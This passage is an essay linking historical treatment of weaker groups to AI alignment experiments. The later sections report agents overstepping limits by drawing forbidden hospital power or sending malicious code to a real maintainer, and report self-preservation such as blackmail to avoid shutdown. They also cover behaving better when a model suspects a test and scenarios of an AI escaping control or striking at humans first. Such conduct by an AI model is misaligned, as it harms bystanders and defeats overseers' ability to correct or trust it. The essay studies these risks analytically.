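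Hume used "justice" mainly to mean the rules of property and promises, which he thought had no basis except their usefulness. These rules are useful only in certain conditions, which the philosopher John Rawls later called the circumstances of justice. Goods must be moderately scarce. Nobody divides up the air, because there is enough for everyone, and survivors of a shipwreck grab whatever will save them without asking who owns it. People must also be only moderately generous, since those who loved their neighbours as themselves would not need property. And they must be roughly equal in power, because the strong gain nothing from rules that protect people who can't hurt them.

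Abundance in this account means having plenty of the particular thing both sides want. Hume noted that in large, fertile countries with few inhabitants, people treat land much as they treat air. A rich country can still want more farmland than it has, and its general wealth then does little to help the people living on the land it wants.

Hume thought humans really were in this position towards animals. He added that Europeans had been tempted to imagine themselves in the same position towards Native Americans, and had thrown off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity". His own example therefore gives little reason to expect the gentle treatment he thought the weak could claim.

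Many philosophers now deny that justice depends on bargaining power. In a 1990 essay, Buchanan defended "subject-centered" justice, the view that we owe people justice because of their own needs and capacities. One of his arguments against limiting justice to those who can contribute to cooperation is that a society partly decides who can contribute when it chooses how to organise its work. Someone who can't read may contribute fully in a farming village but be unemployable in a city of offices. If justice covers only contributors, nobody can object that the choice was unfair to the people it shut out. The philosopher Brian Barry added that people usually think justice matters most where power is most unequal.

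I find no good Humean answer to that if Hume's account is read as a claim about what the strong owe the weak. But the account is also a prediction about behaviour, and Buchanan's argument doesn't count against the prediction.

### From treaties to seizure on the American frontier

The United States took land across North America from Native peoples who became steadily less able to resist. In *Raid or Trade?*, the economists Anderson and McChesney (1994) asked why the government bought land by treaty in some periods and fought for it in others.

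War wastes lives, crops and labour. If both sides agree on who would probably win, they can strike a bargain that reflects the likely result and avoid these losses. The legal scholar Eric Kades explains in *The Dark Side of Efficiency* (2000) that neither side will accept less in peace than it expects to get from war.

As an invented example, suppose a tract of land is worth 100 to each side, the settlers have a 60 percent chance of winning a war for it, and war would cost each side 15. War is then worth 60 − 15 = 45 to the settlers and 40 − 15 = 25 to the tribe. The tribe will sell for anything above 25 and the settlers will pay up to 55, so a price between the two would leave both better off than war. The table keeps the tribe's cost of war at 15 and changes the other numbers.

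| Situation | Settlers' chance of winning | Settlers' cost of war | Least the tribe would accept | Most the settlers would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough equality | 60% | 15 | 25 | 55 |
| The settlers grow stronger | 90% | 15 | 0 | 25 |
| Taxpayers elsewhere pay for the army | 90% | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Settlers' greater strength lowers the price they pay for land but doesn't by itself cause war. Wars commonly start from overconfidence, when the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 100 percent. If war would cost the two sides a total of 30 percent of the land's value, their estimates must add up to more than 130 percent before a deal becomes impossible. If taxpayers elsewhere cover the settlers' half of that cost, anything over 115 percent is enough. Lowering the settlers' cost of fighting therefore reduces the price of land and makes war more likely.

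The historical record broadly fits. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* reports Anderson and McChesney's finding that treaties with Indians far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840, but battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades. Early American leaders had good reason to buy Indian land rather than fight for it. One in twelve of Plymouth Colony's adult men died in King Philip's War in the 1670s, and George Washington advised Congress in 1783 that it could get the land by purchase "at less expense" than by war.

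Anderson and McChesney attribute much of the later change to the standing army, which the country established during the Mexican War of the 1840s and enlarged in the Civil War. Before that, settlers who wanted Indian land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia. The Mises Institute's *The Standing Army* reports their estimates that the new army added almost 12 battles a year and the Civil War build-up about 25, after allowing for population change and newly settled land. Bargaining also became harder as the frontier moved west. The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* explains that eastern tribes farmed land that other tribes recognised as theirs, while Plains tribes followed the bison and had less clearly defined claims.

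The estimates may exaggerate the army's effect, since Congress may have kept a larger army when it expected more fighting. Congress also ended treaty-making in 1871 partly for the unrelated reason that the House of Representatives resented paying for agreements that only the Senate could approve.

A more serious difficulty is deciding what counts as trade. Kades argues that American officials combined purchase with threats and encouraged dense settlement, which spread disease and thinned out the game that tribes lived on. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the Supreme Court confirmed that only the government could buy Indian land, so no rival bidder could push up the price. *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism* (Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo, 2020) adds such tactics to a formal model, in which settlers choose how much violence to use before making an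 offer and use it to pay less. When outside supporters make resistance easier for the Indigenous group, the settlers use less violence and pay more.

In their model, a deal also becomes less likely when a people is more attached to its land. If the tribe in the example above valued its land at 200, war would be worth 80 − 15 = 65 to it, more than the 55 the settlers would pay. War could then break out even if both sides judged the odds correctly.

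The removal of the Cherokee shows that a treaty did not always mean a group had agreed to its terms. The Cherokee farmed valuable land in Georgia, where prospectors had found gold, and by the 1830s they were no military danger to the United States. In 1835 a minority faction signed a treaty giving up the Cherokee Nation's territory. The army forced most of the remaining Cherokee west in 1838, and thousands died. A study that only counted treaties and battles would wrongly classify the removal as trade because it followed a treaty.

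Yet the Indian Removal Act of 1830 had passed the House by only 102 votes to 97. Much of the opposition came from northern states, whose voters were just as secure as Georgians but had no Cherokee land to gain. Security may have made northerners more willing to defend outsiders, but it did not have the same effect where voters stood to gain land.

### Cotton and slavery

Rising demand for cotton gave planters more reason to keep people enslaved. In the decades after American independence, northern states began to abolish slavery, and in 1782 Virginia made it easier for owners to free people. Then the cotton gin, a machine patented in 1794 that separated fibre from seeds, let planters supply Britain's new mills. Between 1790 and 1860, the annual crop grew from a few thousand bales to about four million, and the number of enslaved people rose from about 700,000 to nearly four million. Owners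 and traders moved roughly a million of them from older states to the cotton frontier, often separating families.

Free people in the cotton states became some of the richest in the country, and their moral concern narrowed. From 1806, Virginia required newly freed people to leave the state within a year. Politicians who would once have called slavery a necessary evil began to defend it as "a positive good", as Senator John C. Calhoun called it in 1837.

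Fear contributed too. Virginia passed the 1806 law a few years after officials discovered a planned slave revolt, and restrictions tightened again after Nat Turner's rebellion in 1831. But planters were in danger largely because they held people captive for profit. Exploitation came first here and created much of the threat, which reverses the theory's usual order.

The historian Patrick Wolfe argued that American ideas about race followed what white people wanted from each group. A child born to an enslaved mother was a slave, and any known African ancestry tended to make a person black, which increased the supply of labour. But Native Americans who married outsiders could stop counting as native, which left fewer people with a claim to land. Both relationships were driven by resources, but planters had to keep people captive to use their labour, whereas settlers could use land after driving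 its people out.

### Thinking less of the animals people eat

Most people eat meat, and most also dislike the idea of hurting animals. The psychologists Steve Loughnan, Nick Haslam and Brock Bastian tested whether people ease this conflict by lowering their opinion of the animals. In an experiment published in 2010, they gave participants either dried beef or nuts and then asked about their moral concern for animals. Those who ate beef felt obliged to show concern for fewer animals and gave a cow lower moral standing.

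In a 2012 paper with Helena Radke, they asked meat eaters to judge the mental capacities of farm animals. Participants rated an animal's capacities lower when they read that it would be slaughtered than when they read that it would be moved to another field. In another experiment, people who expected to eat meat a few minutes later gave lower ratings than people who expected to eat fruit.

Participants might have been repeating what they had always told themselves about familiar animals like cows and sheep, so Boyka Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian used an animal that few participants knew, a tree kangaroo from Papua New Guinea. Participants who read that local people ate it thought it less capable of suffering, and so less deserving of concern. The effect depended on people regarding the animal as food, and whether they killed it made little difference.

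These participants were well fed and the cows posed no threat to them, so being useful was enough to lower the animals' moral standing somewhat. However, the experiments measured written answers within minutes, so they don't show how much of people's lasting indifference to farm animals comes from eating them. Part of the link may exist because people choose to eat animals they already thought dull.

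Wealth has greatly increased the number of animals people use. Farmers now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens. China's meat supply rose from under 5 kilograms per person in 1961 to around 60 kilograms in recent years as the country grew richer. A poor family that eats meat once a month harms far fewer chickens than a rich one does, though it may care no more about them.

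Rich countries have also passed most of the laws that protect farm animals. The European Union banned bare battery cages for laying hens from 2012, and in 2018 about 63 percent of California's voters supported a ban on selling eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in very small spaces. By 2024 roughly 40 percent of American hens lived outside cages, up from a few percent in 2010. Voters who backed such rules accepted slightly higher prices, as the luxury-good hypothesis predicts.

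The reforms give hens more room, but farmers still kill them when they lay fewer eggs. America's federal law on humane slaughter doesn't cover poultry, which makes up well over nine-tenths of the land animals killed there. This is close to what Hume described, in which animals get some gentle treatment but no right that could stop people from taking what they want. Bayesian Investor thinks that cost, more than ethical insight, determines how people treat factory-farmed chickens, and that wealth only weakly improves how people treat animals. The reforms so far support this, since larger cages make eggs slightly more expensive, while ending the use of hens would mean giving up eggs.

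Working horses show what can happen when people stop needing an animal. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 but only about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and lorries had taken over their work. Owners no longer had a reason to keep so many, so they sent many to slaughter and did not breed replacements. The horses that remained were increasingly kept for sport or company by owners wealthy enough to treat them kindly, and they probably had easier lives than plough horses did.

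### Wars that needed Black Americans

A secure group's need for a weaker group can also help the weaker group. The political scientists Klinkner and Smith argue in *The Unsteady March* (1999) that Black Americans made major gains only when three conditions came together: a large war that required their service, an enemy who led American politicians to justify the war in the language of equality, and organisations strong enough to hold those politicians to that language. After each period of gains, progress stalled or reversed. Frederick Douglass warned of this danger in 1865, when he asked whether Black Americans would be "citizens in war, and aliens in peace".

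The Civil War is their best case. About 180,000 Black men served in the Union army, and Abraham Lincoln said in 1864 that without the military posts they held, he would have to abandon the war within three weeks. Constitutional amendments then ended slavery and promised citizenship and voting rights, though by the early twentieth century southern states had taken the vote away from most Black men.

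Outside threats have sometimes widened inclusion at home, the opposite of what a simple threat theory predicts. In 1941, as American factories prepared for war, the union leader A. Philip Randolph threatened to bring up to 100,000 marchers to Washington. President Roosevelt responded by banning racial discrimination in the defence industries, and Randolph called off the march. During the Cold War, the Justice Department told the Supreme Court that segregation was helping Soviet propaganda. Writing in The New York Review of Books, the historian John Higham similarly traced three cycles of racial reform, beginning with the American Revolution, and found that a major victorious war had given each of them a strong push.

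One objection is that a few wars can't support so broad a pattern. A reviewer of *The Unsteady March* complained that it covers everything before the twentieth century in about sixty pages. The First World War also fits the pattern poorly. More than 350,000 Black Americans served in it, yet white mobs attacked Black communities in more than two dozen places in 1919. Klinkner and Smith can answer that not all three conditions were present, but with three conditions and so few wars, they could explain away most exceptions.

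The Confederacy's history suggests that need alone is not enough to make a group include outsiders. It was desperately short of soldiers and had millions of enslaved people, yet it did not agree to enlist them until March 1865, a few weeks before its main army surrendered. The Confederate general Howell Cobb, who preferred to risk losing the war, had warned that "if slaves will make good soldiers our whole theory of slavery is wrong". In the North, need gave Black people and their allies an opening, but they still had to organise to use it.

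A comparison from the Second World War better isolates the effect of need. In 1942 the American government began removing about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast and confining them in camps. White farmers who competed with them had lobbied for their removal. Hawaii had more reason to be afraid, since it was closer to Japan and had already been attacked, but the authorities there interned only 1 or 2 percent of a Japanese population of nearly 160,000. They made up more than a third of Hawaii's people, and its economy and defence works could hardly run without them. Need was not the only difference, because ships were also scarce and martial law gave the army other means of control.

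### When does being needed help?

Buchanan and Powell accept that opportunities for cooperation can counterbalance signs of threat, as they did in Hawaii. But need seems to protect people in two ways. First, it discourages killing them or driving them away, because the stronger group would lose whatever they provide. Enslaved workers had at least this protection, but the Cherokee did not. Kades suggests that need also explains why the French got on better with Native Americans than the British did. French fur traders depended on skilled native trappers, while British farmers wanted to clear the forests where those trappers hunted.

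To win rights, the weaker group must also be able to withhold what the stronger group wants. Randolph could threaten a march, whereas a field hand in Mississippi risked a whipping or death if he stopped work. In 1970 the economist Evsey Domar argued that a shortage of labour can lead to either freedom or bondage, depending largely on whether landowners can get the state to stop workers from leaving. After the Black Death made labour scarce, workers in much of western Europe eventually won better terms. Labour was also scarce in Russia some two centuries later, but there the state helped landlords tie peasants to the land.

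Cotton and meat are a greater problem for Buchanan and Powell's theory, because in both cases the profit from using others grew as people became richer. Buchanan and Powell never claimed that safety and plenty were enough for moral inclusion, but if they aren't, we can predict little from them about how a secure group will treat anyone whose land, labour or body is worth taking. Its members seem most generous when they give up little by it, as the northern congressmen did when they voted against Indian removal.

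Protection based on need also lasts only until the stronger party, whether a country or an AI, finds a substitute. Law can sometimes preserve that protection after the need has ended. Southern states spent decades evading the amendments that followed the Civil War, but the amendments stayed in the Constitution, and in 1954 lawyers for Black schoolchildren used one of them to persuade the Supreme Court to rule against segregated schools.

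## Do today's AI models respond to threat and scarcity as people do?

The evidence so far comes from humans and other animals, and an AI may not react to danger or shortage as they do. Buchanan and Powell argue that humans react as they do because, over a long period, groups that trusted the wrong neighbours suffered for it. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have no such past. They learn to predict text from a large amount of human writing, and their developers then train them to be helpful and to refuse some requests.

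Researchers can still experiment on AI models. They turn a model into an agent by describing a situation to it, asking what it will do, carrying out its answer in a simulated world and describing the result. They can make that world safe or dangerous, rich or poor, and change one condition at a time, which nobody can do with a real society.

### No reaction, a copied one or a calculated one

An AI might lack the human tendency to care less about outsiders under threat or scarcity. A chess program responds to threats on the board but doesn't come to care less about its opponent. If language-model agents are like this, news of dangerous outsiders or a food shortage should not consistently change how they treat others. They could still treat outsiders badly all the time.

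An AI could also copy the reaction from human writing, which is full of sieges, famines and feuds. A model that has learned how such stories continue may act as the characters in them would. It would then react to the language of threat even if there were no danger. It would react to insults to its group's traditions even if it had no traditions, and favour its own group even if researchers had assigned the groups at random. Changing the genre, for example by calling the situation a game, could change what it did.

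An AI could instead work out for itself that harming others is useful. Most goals are easier to reach with more energy, and an agent usually can't reach its goal if someone switches it off. An agent that reasoned this way would respond to what it stood to gain or lose. Symbolic threats and group names would not affect it, and scarcity would matter only if it changed what the agent had to do to reach its goal. Abundance would not stop it from harming people who still had something it could use.

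One model may do more than one of these things, and its later training makes it harder to tell which. A model that stays peaceful under threat may have no hostile reaction, or that training may be suppressing one.

### Feeling threatened in a virtual town

Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, built a virtual town of 25 agents, each with its own personality, and divided them into two arbitrary groups. Over three simulated days, the agents made plans, went to work and talked to one another. The researchers counted hostile acts towards the other group, such as bursting into a discussion to abuse its members. They varied realistic and symbolic threat separately, so that agents faced one, both or neither.

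Realistic threat raised hostility more than symbolic threat did. In the researchers' statistical model of hostile acts per hour, realistic threat had a coefficient of 0.33 and symbolic threat one of 0.16. This means that a one-unit rise in realistic threat multiplied the expected rate of hostile acts by about 1.39 (e^0.33), compared with 1.17 (e^0.16) for symbolic threat. When agents already felt a realistic threat, adding a symbolic one made almost no difference.

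More friendly contact between the groups in one hour was associated with fewer hostile acts in the next (coefficient −0.46). This matches what many psychologists believe about human groups. But the agents met by chance, and those that had friendly conversations may have been less hostile to begin with. The coefficient for contact is also on a different scale from those for threat, so it isn't evidence that contact was the stronger influence.

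The experiment's weak point is how it made the agents feel threatened. The researchers repeatedly inserted a statement, such as "You strongly feel physically threatened by Group B", into what each agent perceived and remembered. Buchanan and Powell's theory has two steps: signs of danger make people feel threatened, and that feeling makes them hostile. Abdurahman and colleagues tested only the second step, because they supplied the feeling themselves. Telling an agent that it strongly feels threatened also more or less tells it what sort of character to play.

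The researchers also looked for something more than obedience to a script. They recorded the model's internal activity as it read short stories about threatening outsiders, and subtracted its activity for similar stories about harmless ones. This gave them a pattern for each kind of threat, and they found one for hostility in a similar way. Adding the hostility pattern to the model's activity while it responded to new encounters raised the average hostility of its responses from 1.63 to 4.44 on a five-point scale. Adding the threat patterns also raised hostility, but much less.

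So the model seems to have internal states that correspond to threat and make it more hostile. But in this test the pattern for symbolic threat had a somewhat larger effect than the one for realistic threat (0.78 standard deviations against 0.55), the opposite of the result in the town. The ranking of the two threats is therefore less certain than the link between threat and hostility.

The agents in the town seem to have been copying human writing. They had no real traditions and nothing to gain by defending any, yet statements about their traditions made them more hostile, almost entirely by increasing their preference for their own group. Abdurahman and colleagues chose models from the French company Mistral because popular models such as ChatGPT and Claude suppress hostility. Their results therefore show what a model can pick up from human writing if its developer does little to train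 it out, but are weaker evidence about the models most people use.

### Taking power from hospitals

*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) varied scarcity instead of threat. Four agents, all copies of the same model, tried to survive for 13 turns. Each agent used one unit of energy a turn and shut down if it ran out, so it needed about 12.5 units in all. Agents could draw on a shared battery, give energy to one another or tap the city's power grid, which supplied 10 units at a time. The researchers told the agents that the grid powered hospitals and homes, that tapping it harmed humans directly, and that it was forbidden.

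Each agent started with 30 units under plenty and 15 at the middle level, and could survive on either amount without doing anything. Under scarcity, each agent started with 10 units and needed another 2.5. The four agents shared a battery that held 10 units, exactly enough for all of them. No agent at any level had to harm people to survive.

Mohammadi and Yavari tested each of 11 models ten times at each level, which took 330 of their 570 runs. They used the other 240 to test a remedy. For eight of the models, the table shows the average number of times per run that the four agents, taken together, tapped the grid.

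| Model | Plenty | Middle | Scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.8 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12.2 | 9.6 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 18.0 | 23.2 | 21.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 27.6 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 34.3 | 36.0 |
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 30.8 | 34.2 |

By the researchers' count, scarcity significantly changed the conduct of five of the 11 models. Four of them were already tapping the grid at least 18 times per run under plenty, and scarcity made their conduct worse. The fifth, Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, went only from no violations to about one per run. Scarcity did not lead any well-behaved model to commit frequent violations.

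The averages differed more between models than between plenty and scarcity. Under plenty, they ranged from 0 to 26.6, while scarcity changed any one model's average by at most 11.6. Under scarcity, only 45 percent of the Claude 3.5 Haiku agents and 40 percent of the Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B agents survived, because they neither tapped the grid nor managed to share out the battery. These agents kept to the rule in conditions where, if the luxury-good hypothesis is right, we would expect people to abandon it.

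Much of the increase in violations happened before agents needed the energy. Qwen 2.5 72B's violations rose by 7.9 between plenty and the middle level, where agents could still survive by doing nothing, and by only 3.7 between the middle level and real scarcity. For Gemini 2.0 Flash the increases were 9.6 and 1.7. An agent that had correctly calculated its needs would not have tapped the grid under plenty or at the middle level. One Gemini agent with 16 units and nine turns left wrote that its power was "dangerously low", mistaking a safe situation for a threat as people do when they fear harmless strangers.

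The results show which models put a goal they had been given above an explicit ban on harming people. They don't show that models want to survive, because Mohammadi and Yavari told the models that survival was their primary goal. The researchers also told them not to waste turns on long negotiations.

Mohammadi and Yavari tested a remedy on two of the models that committed the most violations. After each violation, they added a message telling the agent that it felt a strong sense of guilt and an impulse to put things right. Under scarcity, this message alone cut Gemini 2.0 Flash's violations from 36.0 to 8.8 per run, whereas tripling each agent's starting energy had cut them only to 24.7. The agents also began to apologise and offer energy to one another, as guilty characters in stories tend to do. An agent that was only calculating how to survive would probably not respond so strongly to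 a sentence about guilt.

### Two agents with nothing to eat

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) told the agents only how their simulated world worked, not that they should survive. Agents used energy whether they moved or stood still, and died if they ran out. They could share energy or kill another agent to take its energy. In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere.

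GPT-4o attacked in 83 percent of trials and two Gemini 2.5 models attacked in 50 percent. The other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83 percent of trials. When the researchers added one sentence telling the agents that they were players in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17 percent.

These percentages probably come from only six trials per condition. Masumori and Ikegami don't state the number, but every rate is a multiple of one-sixth, and the averages and spreads they report for sharing are exactly what six trials would give. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and in one of six with it. If the sentence had no effect, a difference this large would occur about 8 percent of the time, according to a standard test for small samples. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from three attacks to none, while Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed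 at three.

Masumori and Ikegami think GPT-4o's aggression may reflect a genuine survival instinct, since it mostly disappeared when the scenario was presented as a game. Copying from human writing explains the drop at least as well, because the energy and the danger of death were the same in both versions and only the kind of story changed. Elsewhere in the paper, they also suggest that models pick up survival habits from human writing.

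Another of their tests makes a fixed survival instinct less likely. They told agents to fetch treasure from the far side of a poisonous area and warned them that entering it would soon kill them. GPT-4o obeyed in only a third of trials, as an agent with a survival instinct might. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had killed to stay alive in half of its earlier trials, walked into the poison every time, apparently prioritizing the assigned task over survival.

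The test with two starving agents had no version with plenty of food, so it can't show how many of the attacks were due to scarcity. In a larger world where food grew back, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash still attacked occasionally. The victims were other AI agents, and a model that would kill a competing program in a simulation might not treat a human the same way.

### Scarcity can reward cooperation

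Scarcity might also affect which agents survive, whatever it does to their attitudes, much as Buchanan and Powell think it weeded out generous groups among early humans. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, simulated a contest for survival among prehistoric hunter-gatherers, using the newer model GPT-5-mini. They assigned each agent one of four moral outlooks, which its children inherited:

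- **Selfish** agents cared only about themselves.
- **Kin-focused** agents cared about their relatives.
- **Reciprocal** agents cared about those who showed similar concern for others.
- **Universal** agents cared about everyone.

With plenty of food, kin-focused agents survived to the end in six of eight runs and universal agents in four. With little food, kin-focused agents died out in all four runs, while reciprocal agents survived in three and universal agents in two. Kin-focused agents did best when food was plentiful, contrary to what a simple reading of the luxury-good hypothesis would suggest.

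Need probably explains the difference. Hunting large animals was dangerous, and agents did better at it together. When food was short, reciprocal agents formed hunting parties and kept out those who took without giving. Threat also mattered, since some kin-focused agents killed selfish agents before those agents could attack them.

Some of this could be luck, since there were so few runs. There were also no rival tribes, so the agents had no outgroup of the kind Buchanan and Powell have in mind. Because Zhou and colleagues assigned the agents' moral outlooks, we can't tell from their results whether scarcity would change a model's own conduct.

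### Does it matter that the outsider is human?

AI agents can favour their own group without any threat or shortage. In 1970, the psychologist Henri Tajfel reported that schoolboys gave more money to members of their own group even when the groups were practically meaningless. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, ran a similar experiment with 64 agents in two groups. Each agent divided points between two others by choosing one of 13 options, and giving more to one always meant giving less to the other. When only one recipient belonged to the agent's own group, agents tended to favour that recipient.

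The bias disappeared when the researchers told the agents that everyone in the other group was human. Agents then chose options near the middle, as they did when both recipients belonged to the same group. But the bias could return if agents were unsure whether they were dealing with humans.

Wang and colleagues think models absorb a general habit of favouring their own side from human writing, and separately learn a rule about treating humans properly, which applies only when they believe a human is present. If that is right, the rule has the same weakness that propagandists exploit when they compare people to vermin. Doubt about whether someone is human may be enough to bring back these agents' bias.

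Still, the agents gave up nothing by being fair. The points went to other recipients and could not be exchanged for anything, and no human stood in the way of an agent's goal. The models' training data probably also included many descriptions of Tajfel's experiment, so the models may have been able to predict the result when both recipients were agents.

A more serious test came about by accident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The model also had access to the real internet. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), in the worst case the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no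 real-world harm. Anthropic, the model's developer, had turned off its usual cybersecurity safeguards for the test. The model exceeded its permitted scope in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If that mistake was the whole explanation, correcting it should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident in a simulation. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, inserting up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test.

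When the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly after about four additions, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the limits of the task. It still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples.

Other recent models behaved similarly. Six of the seven models the researchers compared, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they also answered that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

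Only 11 to 57 percent of the attacking runs, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. When Mythos 5 did consider whether the maintainer was real, it often used bad arguments to conclude that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence, although a human programmer who used such an assistant would have one too. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that this was "motivated reasoning" toward whatever conclusion allowed the task to continue. People who are about to eat meat similarly lower their opinion of the animal's mind, though the causes may be quite different.

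This investigation did not vary threat or scarcity, so it doesn't show how Mythos 5 responds to either. But the maintainer posed no danger to the model, and the model lacked nothing it needed to survive. It attacked because the maintainer's project looked like a route to the data. This resembles the resource-driven relations between settlers and the Cherokee more than a response to fear, and giving the model more security or resources would not obviously have helped.

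It also suggests why the human label worked in one experiment and failed in the other. Wang and colleagues' agents could be fair to humans without giving anything up, while Mythos 5 would have had to give up a promising way of completing its task. Human groups also seem to include outsiders most easily when it requires little sacrifice. But the two studies used different models and very different tasks, so the difference in sacrifice is only one possible explanation.

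### Are the models only playing a part?

An obvious objection to all these experiments is that the models are acting out stories. In a 2023 *Nature* paper, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan and two colleagues argued that a chatbot that appears to want to survive is best understood as playing a character. The prompts in these studies read like the openings of stories about feuds or famine, and a model can continue them in the expected way without fearing or wanting anything.

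The objection is strong against any claim to have found an instinct. Agents became more hostile after reading that they felt threatened, and tapped the grid less after reading that they felt guilty. GPT-4o attacked less after reading that it was in a game, though six trials may be too few to rely on. People also respond to how others describe a situation, but their hunger doesn't depend on the description.

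It is much weaker as a reason not to worry. Shanahan and his colleagues themselves warned that an agent playing a character with a survival instinct could do as much harm as a person who really had one. Mythos 5 sent real malicious code to a real maintainer while treating him as a character in an exercise. If a model copies human reactions to threat, people who depend on its decisions have almost as much reason to care about those reactions as if they were its own.

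Models sometimes behave better when they think a scenario isn't real. In *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 Anthropic study, researchers put models in charge of a fictional company's email. The models read that an executive planned to shut them down and that he was having an affair, and many tried to blackmail him. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed him in 55 percent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5 percent of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. The researchers didn't control what the model concluded, so something else may explain part of the difference, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model was only role-playing.

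That result also makes good behaviour in tests harder to trust. Claude Opus 5.5 was the only model that did not attack in the replays of the Mythos 5 incident, and Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected that its conduct was being tested. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. In other tests, UK AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but it could not rule out that they behaved well because they knew they were being tested.

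Most of the models in the threat and scarcity experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones can plan far longer tasks. The results fit copying human fear better than calculation, partly because the agents were very bad at working out what they needed. An agent with 16 units of energy and nine turns left had no reason to take power from a hospital, and a more capable model would probably notice that. It would then spare the hospital while it had enough energy to reach its goal. But even a model that had never copied human fear could take the power if it needed more.

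## Would a powerful AI have reason to fear humans?

An AI can treat humans as a danger without feeling fear. It needs only a goal and the knowledge that humans could stop it from reaching that goal. Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, complained that writers on AI risk had worried about machines that carry out instructions in a disastrous way, but had neglected the possibility that an AI might come to see humans as a threat to its existence and deliberately try to eliminate them.

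If threat narrows moral concern, an AI that humans could no longer threaten should be easier to live with. But growing stronger would also change how much the AI needed humans, which could cancel the benefit.

### What humans could do to it

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, say that human attacks on an AI include anything that keeps it from pursuing its goals, such as shutting it down, retraining it to want something else or controlling it completely. Its owners could also give nearly all its computers to a newer model. None of this requires malice, since software companies routinely retire old products. An AI whose goals overlap 40 percent with its owner's is worth much less to the owner than a replacement with 80 percent overlap. The law treats the AI as property, so courts and police would take the owner's side.

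These dangers would not all shrink at the same rate as the AI grew stronger. The ratings below are rough.

| What humans could do | Rough parity | AI far stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Shut it down | Possible but uncertain, since it may have copies elsewhere | Very hard once it runs its own machines and power |
| Retrain it | Possible if humans control the working copy | Very hard without its cooperation |
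| Starve it of computing power | A serious danger while humans own the chips | Slight once it can make its own |
| Build a rival | A serious danger | Still a danger if the rival could become as strong |

The longest-lasting danger to a powerful AI may be a rival AI, because humans too weak to fight the first AI might still build another that could. A dominant AI would then have a reason to stop humans from doing AI research, though it wouldn't have to kill them to do that.

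Salib and Goldstein sort AIs by power. Humans can reliably control a low-power AI, and a high-power one could reliably overpower humanity. A wide range of moderate-power systems between them might win or lose a conflict. Fear matters most in this middle range, because the AI is strong enough to fight and still has a lot to lose.

### When defence looks like attack

In a security dilemma, the steps one side takes to protect itself make the other side less safe, so the two can end up fighting even if neither wants to. Suppose an AI copies itself to computers in several countries so that no single company can delete it. Humans see the copies as the start of a takeover and prepare to cut off the data centres, which gives the AI a stronger reason to act first.

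The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that states prefer offense when attacking seems easier than defending and when nobody can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. Both conditions could hold between humans and a powerful AI. The AI could use its copies to survive or to attack, and humans could use an off switch in an emergency or to get rid of an AI that had done nothing wrong. Each side would also want its attack to be final, because an AI that killed one executive to avoid being shut down would face reprisals from many more people, and humans who disabled an AI only briefly might have to fight it again.

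*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) reaches a similar result with a simple model. In this model, the AI strikes first if it gains anything by confronting humans. If it gains exactly nothing, it might wait, but the humans have nothing to gain by waiting, so they strike instead. Peace is stable only if the AI would lose by fighting.

### Why the two sides might not reach a deal

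The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell helped develop the bargaining theory of war, which also explains why the United States often bought Native land instead of fighting for it. The philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the theory to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human labour across much of the economy, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025).

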